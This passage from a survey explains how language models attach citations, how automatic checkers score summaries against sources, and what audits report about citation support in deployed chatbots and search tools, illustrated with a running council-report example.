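The simplest method is to number the pieces of the source and have the model write the numbers. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use a typical format. Software puts an identifier in front of every sentence of the source. The model writes a statement, then the identifiers of the sentences it cites, then the next statement. With *r<sub>i</sub>* for the *i*-th statement, *e<sub>i</sub>* for its citations, *h<sub>i</sub>* for everything the model wrote before that statement, *C* for the numbered source and *Q* for the request:

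$$e_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C, Q, h_i, r_i)$$

The model generates citations in the same loop as the words, and each citation follows the statement it belongs to. In the council example, the model has already written "repairs to two bridges" when it generates the citation number, and 1 is a likely continuation because sentence 1 is about the council approving a bridge repair.

In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to treat citation numbers as generic placeholders, which would explain why they attach wrong numbers or write numbers that match no document. Software can easily reject a citation to sentence 9 of a four-sentence report, but it cannot detect that a 1 should have been a 4. Yu and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of each citation number with the average of the representations of the words in the cited document, and trained the model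 to choose the number that fits best. This improved citation quality by 5.8 per cent on average over the best earlier method.

### A search for support after the text is written

Post-hoc citation adds citations to a finished text. A program takes each statement, searches the source for passages that resemble or imply it, and attaches the best match. This works on any text, including text written by a person. It typically fails by attaching the closest passage when no passage supports the statement. For the two bridges, the program would again cite sentence 1, unless it also tested for support and left the statement uncited.

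*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods in which the model writes citations as it generates an answer with four that add them afterwards (post-hoc), using four datasets. Two university library staff judged samples of the answers and found every statement properly backed in 78 per cent of those with post-hoc citations and 69 per cent of those with citations written during generation. Citations that were invented or pointed to sources outside the collection appeared in 37 per cent of the post-hoc answers and 41 per cent of the others.

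The automatic scores are harder to interpret. On a fact-checking dataset, citations written along the way scored 94 per cent for correctness but only 27 per cent for coverage, while post-hoc citations scored about 75 per cent on both. The paper defines coverage almost exactly as it defines recall, but its formula for correctness combines precision and recall so that a score of 94 requires a recall of at least 89. The coverage score and the recall used to calculate correctness therefore can't be the same measure. The effect of retrieval is much clearer, as it raised the correctness of citations written along the way from 27 to 77 per cent on the same dataset.

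### Passages chosen before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) has the model choose its citations before it writes, rather than after. The model selects short passages from the source and then writes its text from them. These citations were orders of magnitude shorter than those of earlier methods, and people could check facts with them in almost half the time.

The model can still misinterpret the text it selects. If it picks sentences 1 and 4 of the council's report and merges them, the summary will still mention two bridges. But the reader would get both sentences and could see where the second bridge came from.

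### Pointers to exact positions

A developer who wants to highlight the cited passage needs its exact location. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Citations* explains that software splits the document into sentences, and the model writes its citations in a compact internal format. The software then converts them into the cited text and its location, which is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF. For example, the sentence about the cost of the bridge repair runs from character 49 up to, but not including, character 87, counting from zero and including the space after the full stop. Cohere's *RAG Citations* also marks positions in the answer, so one citation can cover just the words "Emperor penguins" and another "Antarctica".

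A citation can point to an exact location even when the passage there does not support the statement. The statement about two bridges, for example, could be returned with a valid pointer to characters 0 to 49. Anthropic does not guarantee that every fact in a requested list will have a citation, so developers have to check. The software also cannot cite images, or scanned pages without extractable text.

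### Quotes that software can match

A model can also quote the source text it relies on for a statement. The software then searches the source for the quote, and an invented or altered quote won't match. The reader can see the evidence next to the statement without opening the document.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in September 2026 with fourteen models and four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model wrote 222 questions from the guidelines, and every tested model received the same retrieved sections. Each had to follow every clinical statement with a section name and a verbatim quote. A program matched the quotes to the source text, allowing for differences in capitals and minor symbols, and an ellipsis in the middle. Another language model then judged whether the quotes supported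 the whole statement. Its judgements agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

| Model | Statements with a matching quote (%) | Fully supported by their quotes (%) | Fully supported after a search for better quotes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
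| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

All the models except three of the smaller ones copied text easily, but they had trouble quoting enough to support the whole statement. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, but its quote gave only the dose and purpose, not the starting week. In most cases where the quote fell short, the statement had added a detail like this. Other statements made a recommendation stronger than the guideline did, or extended it to more patients. Only two of about 7,000 statements with a matching quote were outright contradictions.

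The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had received (last column of the table). Long sentences need more evidence, but that explains only part of the difference between models. An instruction to quote support for every point helped most models but did not close the gap. The conditions were also favourable, since every question had an answer in the guidelines.

For the council summary, a model could quote "approved the bridge repair" after the statement about two bridges. A matching program would confirm that the source contains these exact words, but the reader would still have to compare them with the statement.

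### References that software fills in

SymGen, short for symbolically grounded generation, goes further by having the model write references to the facts instead of the facts themselves. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which starts from structured data, such as a table of basketball statistics in which every value has a field name. The model writes a report with field names in double curly brackets where the values should go. A simple program then replaces each field name with its value, so that "visitor.city" becomes "Portland", and links the value to its place in the table. The model can also write a sum of two fields, which the program calculates. In an indirect variant, the model writes ordinary prose first and then rewrites it with field names, which takes about twice as much output.

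In 20 basketball reports from each of two models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 99 per cent of the references checked pointed to the right field. Searching finished text for values and linking them back to the table got only 35 and 46 per cent right, because the same number can occur in many fields. When a model named a field that did not exist, the program printed "undefined". This happened in up to 4 per cent of the texts in a test, and up to 2 per cent of texts failed completely. The prose was about as good as usual for short biographies and somewhat worse for basketball reports.

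These failures are visible, but *Making it easier to verify an AI model’s responses*, an article from MIT EECS, the department where most of the researchers work, warns that a person checking the text may miss a value copied accurately from the wrong field. The data also doesn't constrain the words between the references. If the council published a table with the number of approved repairs, SymGen could print "1" from it, but the model could still write "completed" where the council had only "approved". The council's report is prose, so someone would first have to turn it into a table, and could make the same mistake about the bridges while doing so.

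### How much text a citation should cover

Most of these methods require a choice about how much of the source each citation covers. Citations usually cover single sentences because these are quick to read, but a sentence may depend on its neighbours. For example, sentence 2 of the council's report gives the cost of "the work", but readers need sentence 1 to know which work that is.

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (April 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured how the length of the cited passages affects citation quality. They divided long documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and had four open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answer 585 questions and cite the chunks by number. Their score, citation F1, combines precision (the share of cited chunks that are relevant) with recall (how fully the cited text as a whole supports the statement). Because larger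 chunks contain more text, the researchers compared only statements that cited about the same number of sentences.

The best chunk size beat the smallest one available by 2 to 97 per cent, with a median of 40 per cent. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the best size was four or eight sentences, roughly a paragraph. The correctness of the answers hardly changed. In the paper's example, a model correctly answers a question about a relative of a man named Alberic III. The source gives his name in one sentence and the relationship in the sentences around it. With single-sentence chunks, the model cites the sentence with the name, which doesn't support the answer by itself. With paragraph-sized chunks, one citation covers both the name and the relationship.

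The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A chunk of eight sentences counts as relevant in the precision score if any one of them is relevant, which favours large chunks. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not have this bias and was also usually best below the largest chunk size. This is a good argument against very large chunks but a weaker one against single sentences.

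Matching by amount of text is also flawed, because the single-sentence group probably contains more of the difficult statements. Among statements that cite 8 to 15 sentences, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.37 with single sentences and 0.67 with chunks of eight. A statement needs only one citation to enter this group if the chunks have eight sentences, but at least eight if they have one. In a simpler test that avoids this problem, the researchers chose one chunk size for each dataset using half of the questions and applied it to the other half. Scores were 16 to 30 per cent higher than with single sentences.

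Citing single sentences may not help people much either, if a model spreads its citations over many of them. Models in the group just described cited about nine single sentences per statement, and only 30 to 39 per cent of those were relevant. When the researchers checked 200 statements by hand, they often had to read beyond the cited text if the chunks had one or two sentences. With chunks of 16 or more, the main task was finding the relevant part. They did not time their checks, so the best chunk size for a human reader is still unknown. For the council's report, citing all four sentences as one chunk would show the postponed vote to anyone checking the statement about the two bridges.

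### Citing a source the model did not use

A citation can pass every check described so far and still be unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Post-hoc citations fail the second condition by design, because the search does not take into account how the model arrived at its text. Citations that a model writes itself may be faithful, but this is not guaranteed.

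Their experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered search users' real questions with five Wikipedia passages in its context. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage and asked again. If the new answer contained the same phrase, they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage. It did so in 12 per cent of cases when the passage was random, 57 per cent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else.

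The two high figures do not reliably measure how often the model answered from memory, because even a model that reads its sources may treat a passage about penguins that suddenly mentions the Emperor penguin as reasonable support. The 12 per cent figure for random passages is harder to explain this way, and it is close to what Khan and Bhuyan later found with better controls.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether models answer from memory instead of from the passages they are given. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the original number must have got it from memory. This happened in 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the cases they could decide, across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters.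 The rate tended to rise with size within one family of models. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for the other answers.

The rate depends on how odd the false number is. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it was 8.5 per cent when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 17.6 per cent when they moved it by more than a century. Some of these models may normally use the passage and fall back on memory only when the passage looks absurd. The test is also easy to get wrong. An early version left the original year in the passage titles, where the models could read it, which roughly doubled the rates.

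A model that can answer a question from memory may still follow the passage it is given. One model could give 220 of the answers without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it followed the altered passage. *MemoReason* (2026) reports similar evidence. Models did worse on documents about fictitious things than on the originals about real ones, so familiarity affects their performance. But when OLMo-3 7B-Think got a fictitious version wrong, it gave the real-world answer only about 1 per cent of the time.

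van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what happens inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when it decides whether to cite. They gave it a question such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. Then they copied intermediate results from one run into the other, one part of the network at a time. After each copy, they measured whether the model had become more likely to open a citation bracket than to end the sentence.

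The decision to cite a document is spread across many parts of the model. Early layers mark that the same name, "Uganda" in this example, occurs in both the document and the question. Many components in the middle layers pass this on, and later layers add up the signals. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be decisive if the citation recorded where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering and is based on matching names.

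Their interventions fit this account. Strengthening the components they had identified by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations and barely affected the answers. But the evidence comes from one small model and very simple questions. On questions that need several documents, the same change raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1 per cent to only 2.4 per cent.

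### Rewarding citations that pass an ablation test

If citing and answering are separate, training might bring them together. SelfCite, the method of Chuang and colleagues, rewards a model for citing sentences that affect its own output. For a statement *r* with cited sentences *E* in a source *C*, it computes two changes in log-probability. The first is how far the statement's log-probability falls when the cited sentences are missing, which shows whether they are necessary. The second is how well it holds up when they are the only sentences left, which shows whether they are sufficient. The log-probability under the full source cancels out when the two are added:

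$$\text{reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

This method needs no human labels. In its simplest form, the model writes ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. To avoid the extra computation, the researchers also trained the model to prefer the selected citations over its original ones, using about 2,000 documents and questions. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences to remove the difference in length.

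On a set of long documents, citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with the choice among ten, to 77.9 with training, and to 79.1 with both. ContextCite, the ablation method described earlier, scored 68.9 with a different model and 256 runs per statement. These scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited text supports the statement, so they show that rewarding influence improves support but don't measure how faithful the citations became.

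When the statement is wrong, a citation can meet one goal without meeting the other. SelfCite changes only the citation, so the summary would still mention two bridges. The reward would probably favour citing sentences 1 and 4 together because they made the model write "two", even though they do not support the statement.

The reward is also weak at recognising when a model has answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested its two components on their altered passages, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Necessity averaged 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51.

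### When the origin of a statement matters

Sentence 2 is good evidence for someone who only wants to know what the bridge repair costs, even if the model's figure came from a newspaper in its training data. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage cannot confirm a statement that was not generated from it, but this is wrong for a reader who opens the passage and understands it.

Wallat and colleagues are concerned about law and medicine, where documents are complex and checking a statement against them takes expertise. Readers in these fields may rely on a citation as a sign that the model worked from the document. Van Dort and Heuss extend this concern to people who use AI as a main source of information and cannot judge the underlying documents.

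Where a claim comes from also matters when its source changes. If the council raises the cost to 2.6 million euros, a model that works from the report will update its summary, while one that works from memory may still write 2.4 million and cite the revised sentence. When sources disagree, a model that looks for a passage to match its memory will cite the source that matches and leave out the others. Each citation would be correct, but the reader wouldn't learn that the sources disagree.

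Wallat and colleagues want a model that answers from memory to cite itself or omit the citation. That requires knowing when the model has answered from memory. The best signal Abbas and colleagues found was how much the passages changed the model's prediction of the disputed number, but at most 45 per cent of the statements they flagged this way came from memory.

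## Checking a summary against its source automatically

With a citation, the reader still has to compare the statement with the cited passage. A checker is software that makes this comparison automatically. It takes a source and a statement and labels the statement as supported or not supported, often with a probability.

By the usual convention, which Do Rosario and Atef (2026) also follow in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, a true claim counts as unsupported if the source document does not imply it. If the council summary said that the bridge crosses a river and the source did not imply this, a checker should flag the claim even if everyone in town knows it is true. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that people deliberately add background more often than models, whose additions are more often invented, so checking against the source alone penalises human writers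 more.

### From a summary to a score

The standard procedure starts by splitting the summary into claims that each contain one fact. A language model usually does the splitting. The council summary gives four claims:

1. The council approved repairs.
2. The repairs are to two bridges.
3. The work will cost 2.4 million euros.
4. Traffic will be diverted for six weeks.

Without this step, a checker may accept a whole sentence because the source supports part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error. Sentence 1 of the report supports the approval, so the checker could also accept "two bridges" by mistake.

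Splitting a summary into claims can cause errors. A claim that loses its "not" means the opposite, so the instructions in *TriQua* (2026) require the model to keep the negation in the claim. Asking a model to repair its own list of claims does not always help, because it can create new compound claims while fixing old ones, according to *CREDENCE* (2026).

Some claims, such as the one about "the work", also don't make sense on their own. Many systems therefore rewrite each claim to stand alone, which *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) calls decontextualization. This can spread an error from one claim to another. If the program uses the summary to replace "the work", claim 3 becomes "The repairs to two bridges will cost 2.4 million euros", and the checker will reject a correct cost because of a mistake in the summary's previous sentence.

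The program then looks for the relevant part of the source. The council's report has only four sentences, so the program can compare each claim with all of them. With a long document, it has to search for relevant passages, and if it misses one, a supported claim will look like a hallucination. In this example, claims 1, 3 and 4 pass and claim 2 fails, so the program can highlight "two bridges" and show sentences 1 and 4 of the report next to it.

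Finally, the program combines the verdicts into a score, and the methods for doing this vary a lot. Three of the four claims are supported, so counting claims gives 75 per cent. Counting sentences gives 67 per cent, and a test that requires every claim to be supported gives a fail. Some judges instead rate the whole summary from 1 to 5. The rubric in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) gives a 3 for one clear unsupported claim. One of the scales in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reserves 4 for "minor inaccuracies" and 1 for a summary that "contains hallucinations", and the claim about the two bridges could fall under either. Scores from different tools are therefore not comparable, and the highlighted claim is more useful to a reader than the score.

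### How checkers decide

Many checkers from before 2025 used entailment models. These are small models trained on pairs of texts that people had labelled by whether the second text follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, from 2022, estimates how likely each summary sentence is to follow from each source sentence and combines the results into one score, as *Advantages of Domain Knowledge Injection for Legal Document Summarization* (2026) explains. Its simplest version takes the highest estimate for each summary sentence and averages them. The best match for the incorrect statement "The council approved repairs to two bridges" would be sentence 1, and an entailment model might well give the pair a high score because the wording is so similar. A correct statement that draws on two source sentences can get a low score, since neither sentence implies it alone. AlignScore,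 from 2023, reduces this problem by comparing each summary sentence with longer passages.

Other early checkers, such as QAFactEval, generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source and look for differences between the two sets of answers. For example, the answer to "How many bridges will the council repair?" is "two" in the summary and "one" in the report. The method finds this error only if the program generates that question. "Who approved the repairs?" would miss it, because the answer is "the council" in both texts.

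MiniCheck, from 2024, is a small language model trained specifically to judge whether a document supports a claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset and 21,000 that a much larger model wrote. This version once led the main public ranking, ahead of far larger models. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* attributes that lead to the quality of the training data.

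A large general model can also act as the judge if the prompt contains the source, the summary and instructions. Some prompts use a checklist. The questions in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) include whether the summary turns a possibility into a fact and whether it reports a plan as already carried out. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved nearly every model they tested.

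In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. They are cheap to use. In Do Rosario and Atef's test, the decision model Jev cost about 5 cents to check a thousand claims, compared with $8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Which checkers do best

The main test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its test portion has 29,320 claims. The measure is balanced accuracy:

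$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of supported claims accepted} + \text{share of unsupported claims caught})$$

A checker that accepts everything scores 50 per cent on this measure, which the ranking averages over the eleven datasets. In the table below, the scores in the last three rows come from *ThinknCheck* (2026), and the rest come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

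| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5 |
| Clef | Decision model | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7 |
| ThinknCheck-1B | Small trained checker that writes out its reasoning | 78.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | Small trained checker | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | General model as judge | 75.9 |

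Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. Their system breaks a claim into parts, sends them to models from different providers, and counts a contradiction only if two of the models find it. The 95 per cent interval for its score runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so the ranking of the top systems means little. Combining the models may not be necessary. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the system scored 80.0, while one of its three models, a general-purpose one that the paper does not name, scored 79.6 when given a single question about each claim.

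The best score is only about two points above MiniCheck's, which may be partly because some of the labels are unreliable. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and inspected 344 for which a model had generated a good argument for a verdict that differed from the label. They judged 117 of these labels wrong and 159 of the examples ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname of Manchester United. In others, it was unclear whether a source that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. Two annotators agreed on only 52 per cent of the inspected examples in the first round.

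After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth of nine, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on a related measure. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers looked for labelling mistakes only where models' answers differed from the labels. Even so, checkers are probably better than their scores on LLM-AggreFact suggest, and small differences in those scores are not a good reason to choose one checker over another.

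### Ranking the models that write

Other benchmarks use checkers to rank the models that write summaries. For its hallucination leaderboard, the company Vectara has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own checker, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Vectara does not penalise models for refusing to summarise an article, so it also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

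At the launch of the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent. The pattern still held on 22 October 2026, when the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2 per cent and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6 per cent, according to Hobbs and Hinson. Each rate is the share of a model's summaries that have a problem, so a model that writes longer summaries has more chances to fail. The rates also depend entirely on one checker.

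*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes a judge that is first shown hallucinations people have marked in other models' summaries of the same article. Its judgments match people's notably better than those of existing automatic methods. But it needs human labels for every article, so it is practical for a benchmark but not for someone checking a summary of a new council report.

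Google's FACTS Grounding asks models for long answers based on a document and accepts an answer only if the document supports every claim in it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, because models tend to favour their own writing. The judges also reject evasive answers, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when the user asks why its revenue fell, even if the document supports them. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9, GPT-5 with 69.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0. The first version used the same requests but three older judges, and its early leader was Gemini 2.0 Flash with 83.6, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The new judges and their revised prompt are probably stricter, since newer models are unlikely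 to have become worse at this task.

Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published rates imply that people found 252 supported and 68 unsupported. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected 42 of the 252 and wrongly accepted 35 of the 68. GPT-5 was stricter, wrongly rejecting 69 and wrongly accepting 22. Accepting every answer would have been right 79 per cent of the time, more often than either judge, but would have caught no unsupported answers. Judging a long answer as a whole is harder than judging one claim. A ranking of models can still be correct if such mistakes affect all of them equally, but *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that checkers misestimate accuracy inconsistently from one system to another.

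Audits of deployed systems often rely on the same kind of judge, so its error rates matter there too.

### How many flags are right

Most checkers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it becomes a warning. Suppose a checker reads 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. It catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

$$50 \times 0.80 = 40 \qquad\qquad 950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$$

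The checker raises about 88 flags, of which fewer than half (40) are right, and it misses ten of the 50 errors. A more sensitive threshold might catch 45 errors but wrongly flag 15 per cent of the correct content. It would then raise about 188 flags, with fewer than one in four right.

This imaginary checker has a balanced accuracy of 87.5 per cent, higher than any in the table above. The next table applies the error rates of real checkers to the same 1,000 claims. Two of them come from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries in which people had marked hallucinations. Those rates are for whole responses rather than single claims, so the table is only an illustration.

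| Checker | Unsupported claims caught (of 50) | Supported claims flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary checker | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Decider | 34 | 30 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47 | 274 | 15% |
| GauntletScore | 39 | 172 | 18% |

Decider and GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, 82.7 per cent, but they would be very different to work with. GPT-6 Sol would miss only three errors but flag nearly a third of the text. Hobbs and Hinson worry most about false alarms, which waste an expert's time and teach people to ignore the checker. For Do Rosario and Atef, approving an unsupported claim is worse, because the hallucination then reaches the user marked as approved. On their 495 claims, Jev approved 23 per cent of the unsupported ones and GPT-6 Astra 14 per cent, though their balanced accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. A sensitive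 threshold makes sense for a press officer checking a three-sentence summary, who can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but it may not for someone with a thousand claims to review.

The chance that a flag is right also depends on how often the summarising model makes errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the imaginary checker would raise about 58 flags, of which 8 would be right. As models make fewer errors, a growing share of flags will be false unless checkers also improve.

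### Where checkers go wrong

Claims that combine several passages are hard to check, particularly for small models. In Seo and colleagues' tests, MiniCheck scored 82.0 to o1's 85.4 on the examples from LLM-AggreFact, but trailed it by 10 and 16 points on two datasets that require more complex reasoning. The researchers then trained a checker of similar size on claims built from chains of linked Wikipedia articles. They created unsupported examples by removing some of the articles or changing a detail in the claim. This training raised scores on the two harder datasets by 5 and 8 points.

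Checking a summary in smaller pieces catches more errors but makes checkers too likely to reject paraphrases. On long news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models, which read each summary as a whole, caught 21. GauntletScore made several of the extra catches by checking one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail. On sentences from Wikipedia, it accepted only 71 per cent of the supported claims, while the component model accepted 88 per cent. GauntletScore often rejected a fair paraphrase, or left a claim unconfirmed because a trivial detail was missing.

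Software can compare numbers exactly, but this can reject correct claims. GauntletScore's rule for checking numbers caught 29 unsupported claims and rejected 107 supported ones. A summary that rounds 2.4 million euros to "over two million" is correct, but an exact comparison would reject it. The rule also would not help with the two bridges unless it counted "the bridge" as one bridge.

A check that starts from the summary's claims can't detect omissions. The council summary leaves out the postponed vote, but none of the verdicts on its four claims reflects this. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) measures both factual precision, which is whether a trusted source supports each fact in the generated conclusion, and factual recall, which is whether the conclusion contains each of a list of facts. Apart from the error about the bridges, the council summary covers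 three of the report's four sentences. But a summary is supposed to leave things out, so someone has to decide which facts are essential, and a resident who opposes the second bridge may disagree with the press officer about that.

Text can also mislead when every statement in it passes a claim check. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) had people examine long analyses of cryptocurrencies and identified seven types of error that claim checks do not reliably catch, including errors in how the model reconciles conflicting sources. A language model with a revised rubric could identify critical failures, but its exact scores still did not match the human annotators'.

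A judge may also repeat the summarising model's mistake, and this is more likely if the same model does both jobs. A model that merged sentences 1 and 4 when writing the summary could easily merge them again when checking it. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) calls it circular to trust a model to assess whether it hallucinated. A judge from another provider should help, since different models make partly different errors. Jev and GPT-6 Astra disagreed on 15 per cent of Do Rosario and Atef's claims, and Jev was right in 41 of those 75 cases. But two models can still be wrong about the same claim, and comparing their verdicts will not reveal the error.

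## How often cited sources support the answers of deployed systems

Researchers and news organisations audit chatbots and AI search engines by comparing their answers with the pages they cite, either by hand or with an automatic checker. In 2026, one audit of a Google product found that 11 per cent of claims lacked support, while another audit of the same product found that about 43 per cent of cited statements did. The results differ partly because the auditors counted different things.

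### Recall, precision and coverage

In 2023, Rashkin and colleagues set the basic standard for when a statement is "attributable to an identified source" and showed that people can judge this reliably, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond fabrication*. Roughly, a statement meets the standard if a reader of the source would accept it with "according to this source" in front.

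Citation recall and citation precision apply this standard to a whole text. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that support their statement. The council summary has three statements and two citations. Only the citation for the cost supports its statement, so recall is 1/3 and precision is 1/2.

The statement about traffic lowers recall even though it is correct, because it has no citation. Eswaran and colleagues separate this fault from the other one. They distinguish coverage, the share of statements that have a citation, from attribution accuracy, the share of cited statements that the cited evidence supports. Recall is the product of the two:

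$$\text{recall} = \text{coverage} \times \text{attribution accuracy} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Many audits use neither recall nor precision in this form. The next table applies four common ways of counting to the council summary.

| What the audit counts | Passes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Statements fully supported by their own citations | 1 of 3 | 67% |
| Cited statements supported by their citations | 1 of 2 | 50% |
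| Single facts supported anywhere in the cited document | 3 of 4 | 25% |
| Answers without a serious error | 0 of 1 | 100% |

### Audits of search engines and news assistants

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues audited commercial generative search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The result of SourceCheckup, a later study of medical answers, is harder to compare because two papers describe it differently. Eswaran and colleagues report that 50 to 90 per cent of citations did not fully support the text, while *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives what appears to be the same range for statements. The first description concerns precision, the share of citations that support their text, and the second concerns recall, the share of statements that citations support.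 The range is therefore better used as evidence that the problem was widespread than as a rate to compare with later ones.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism of whether AI search tools could identify where a quotation came from. The researchers gave eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which Google returned the original among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine.

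Across 1,600 queries, the tools seldom declined to answer questions they could not answer correctly, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Some invented links or cited syndicated copies of an article. When a syndicated copy supports a statement as well as the original does, citing it does not lower citation recall, though the original publisher might still consider it a fault. Paid versions gave confident but wrong answers more often than free ones, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee correct citations.

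The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists judge whole answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers and serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31 per cent, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. Results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier that year.

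Forum AI published a comparable study in May 2026, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed. An answer could fail for its accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and only about 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error. Neither the 90 per cent nor the EBU's 45 per cent is a rate of unsupported statements.

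### Fourteen models as research agents

A research agent is a model that searches the web repeatedly and then writes a report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models as the same kind of agent on 130 research questions. Software matched each sentence in the reports to its citations, fetched the cited pages, and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A language model made the last two judgements, and the researchers calibrated the fact check by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts.

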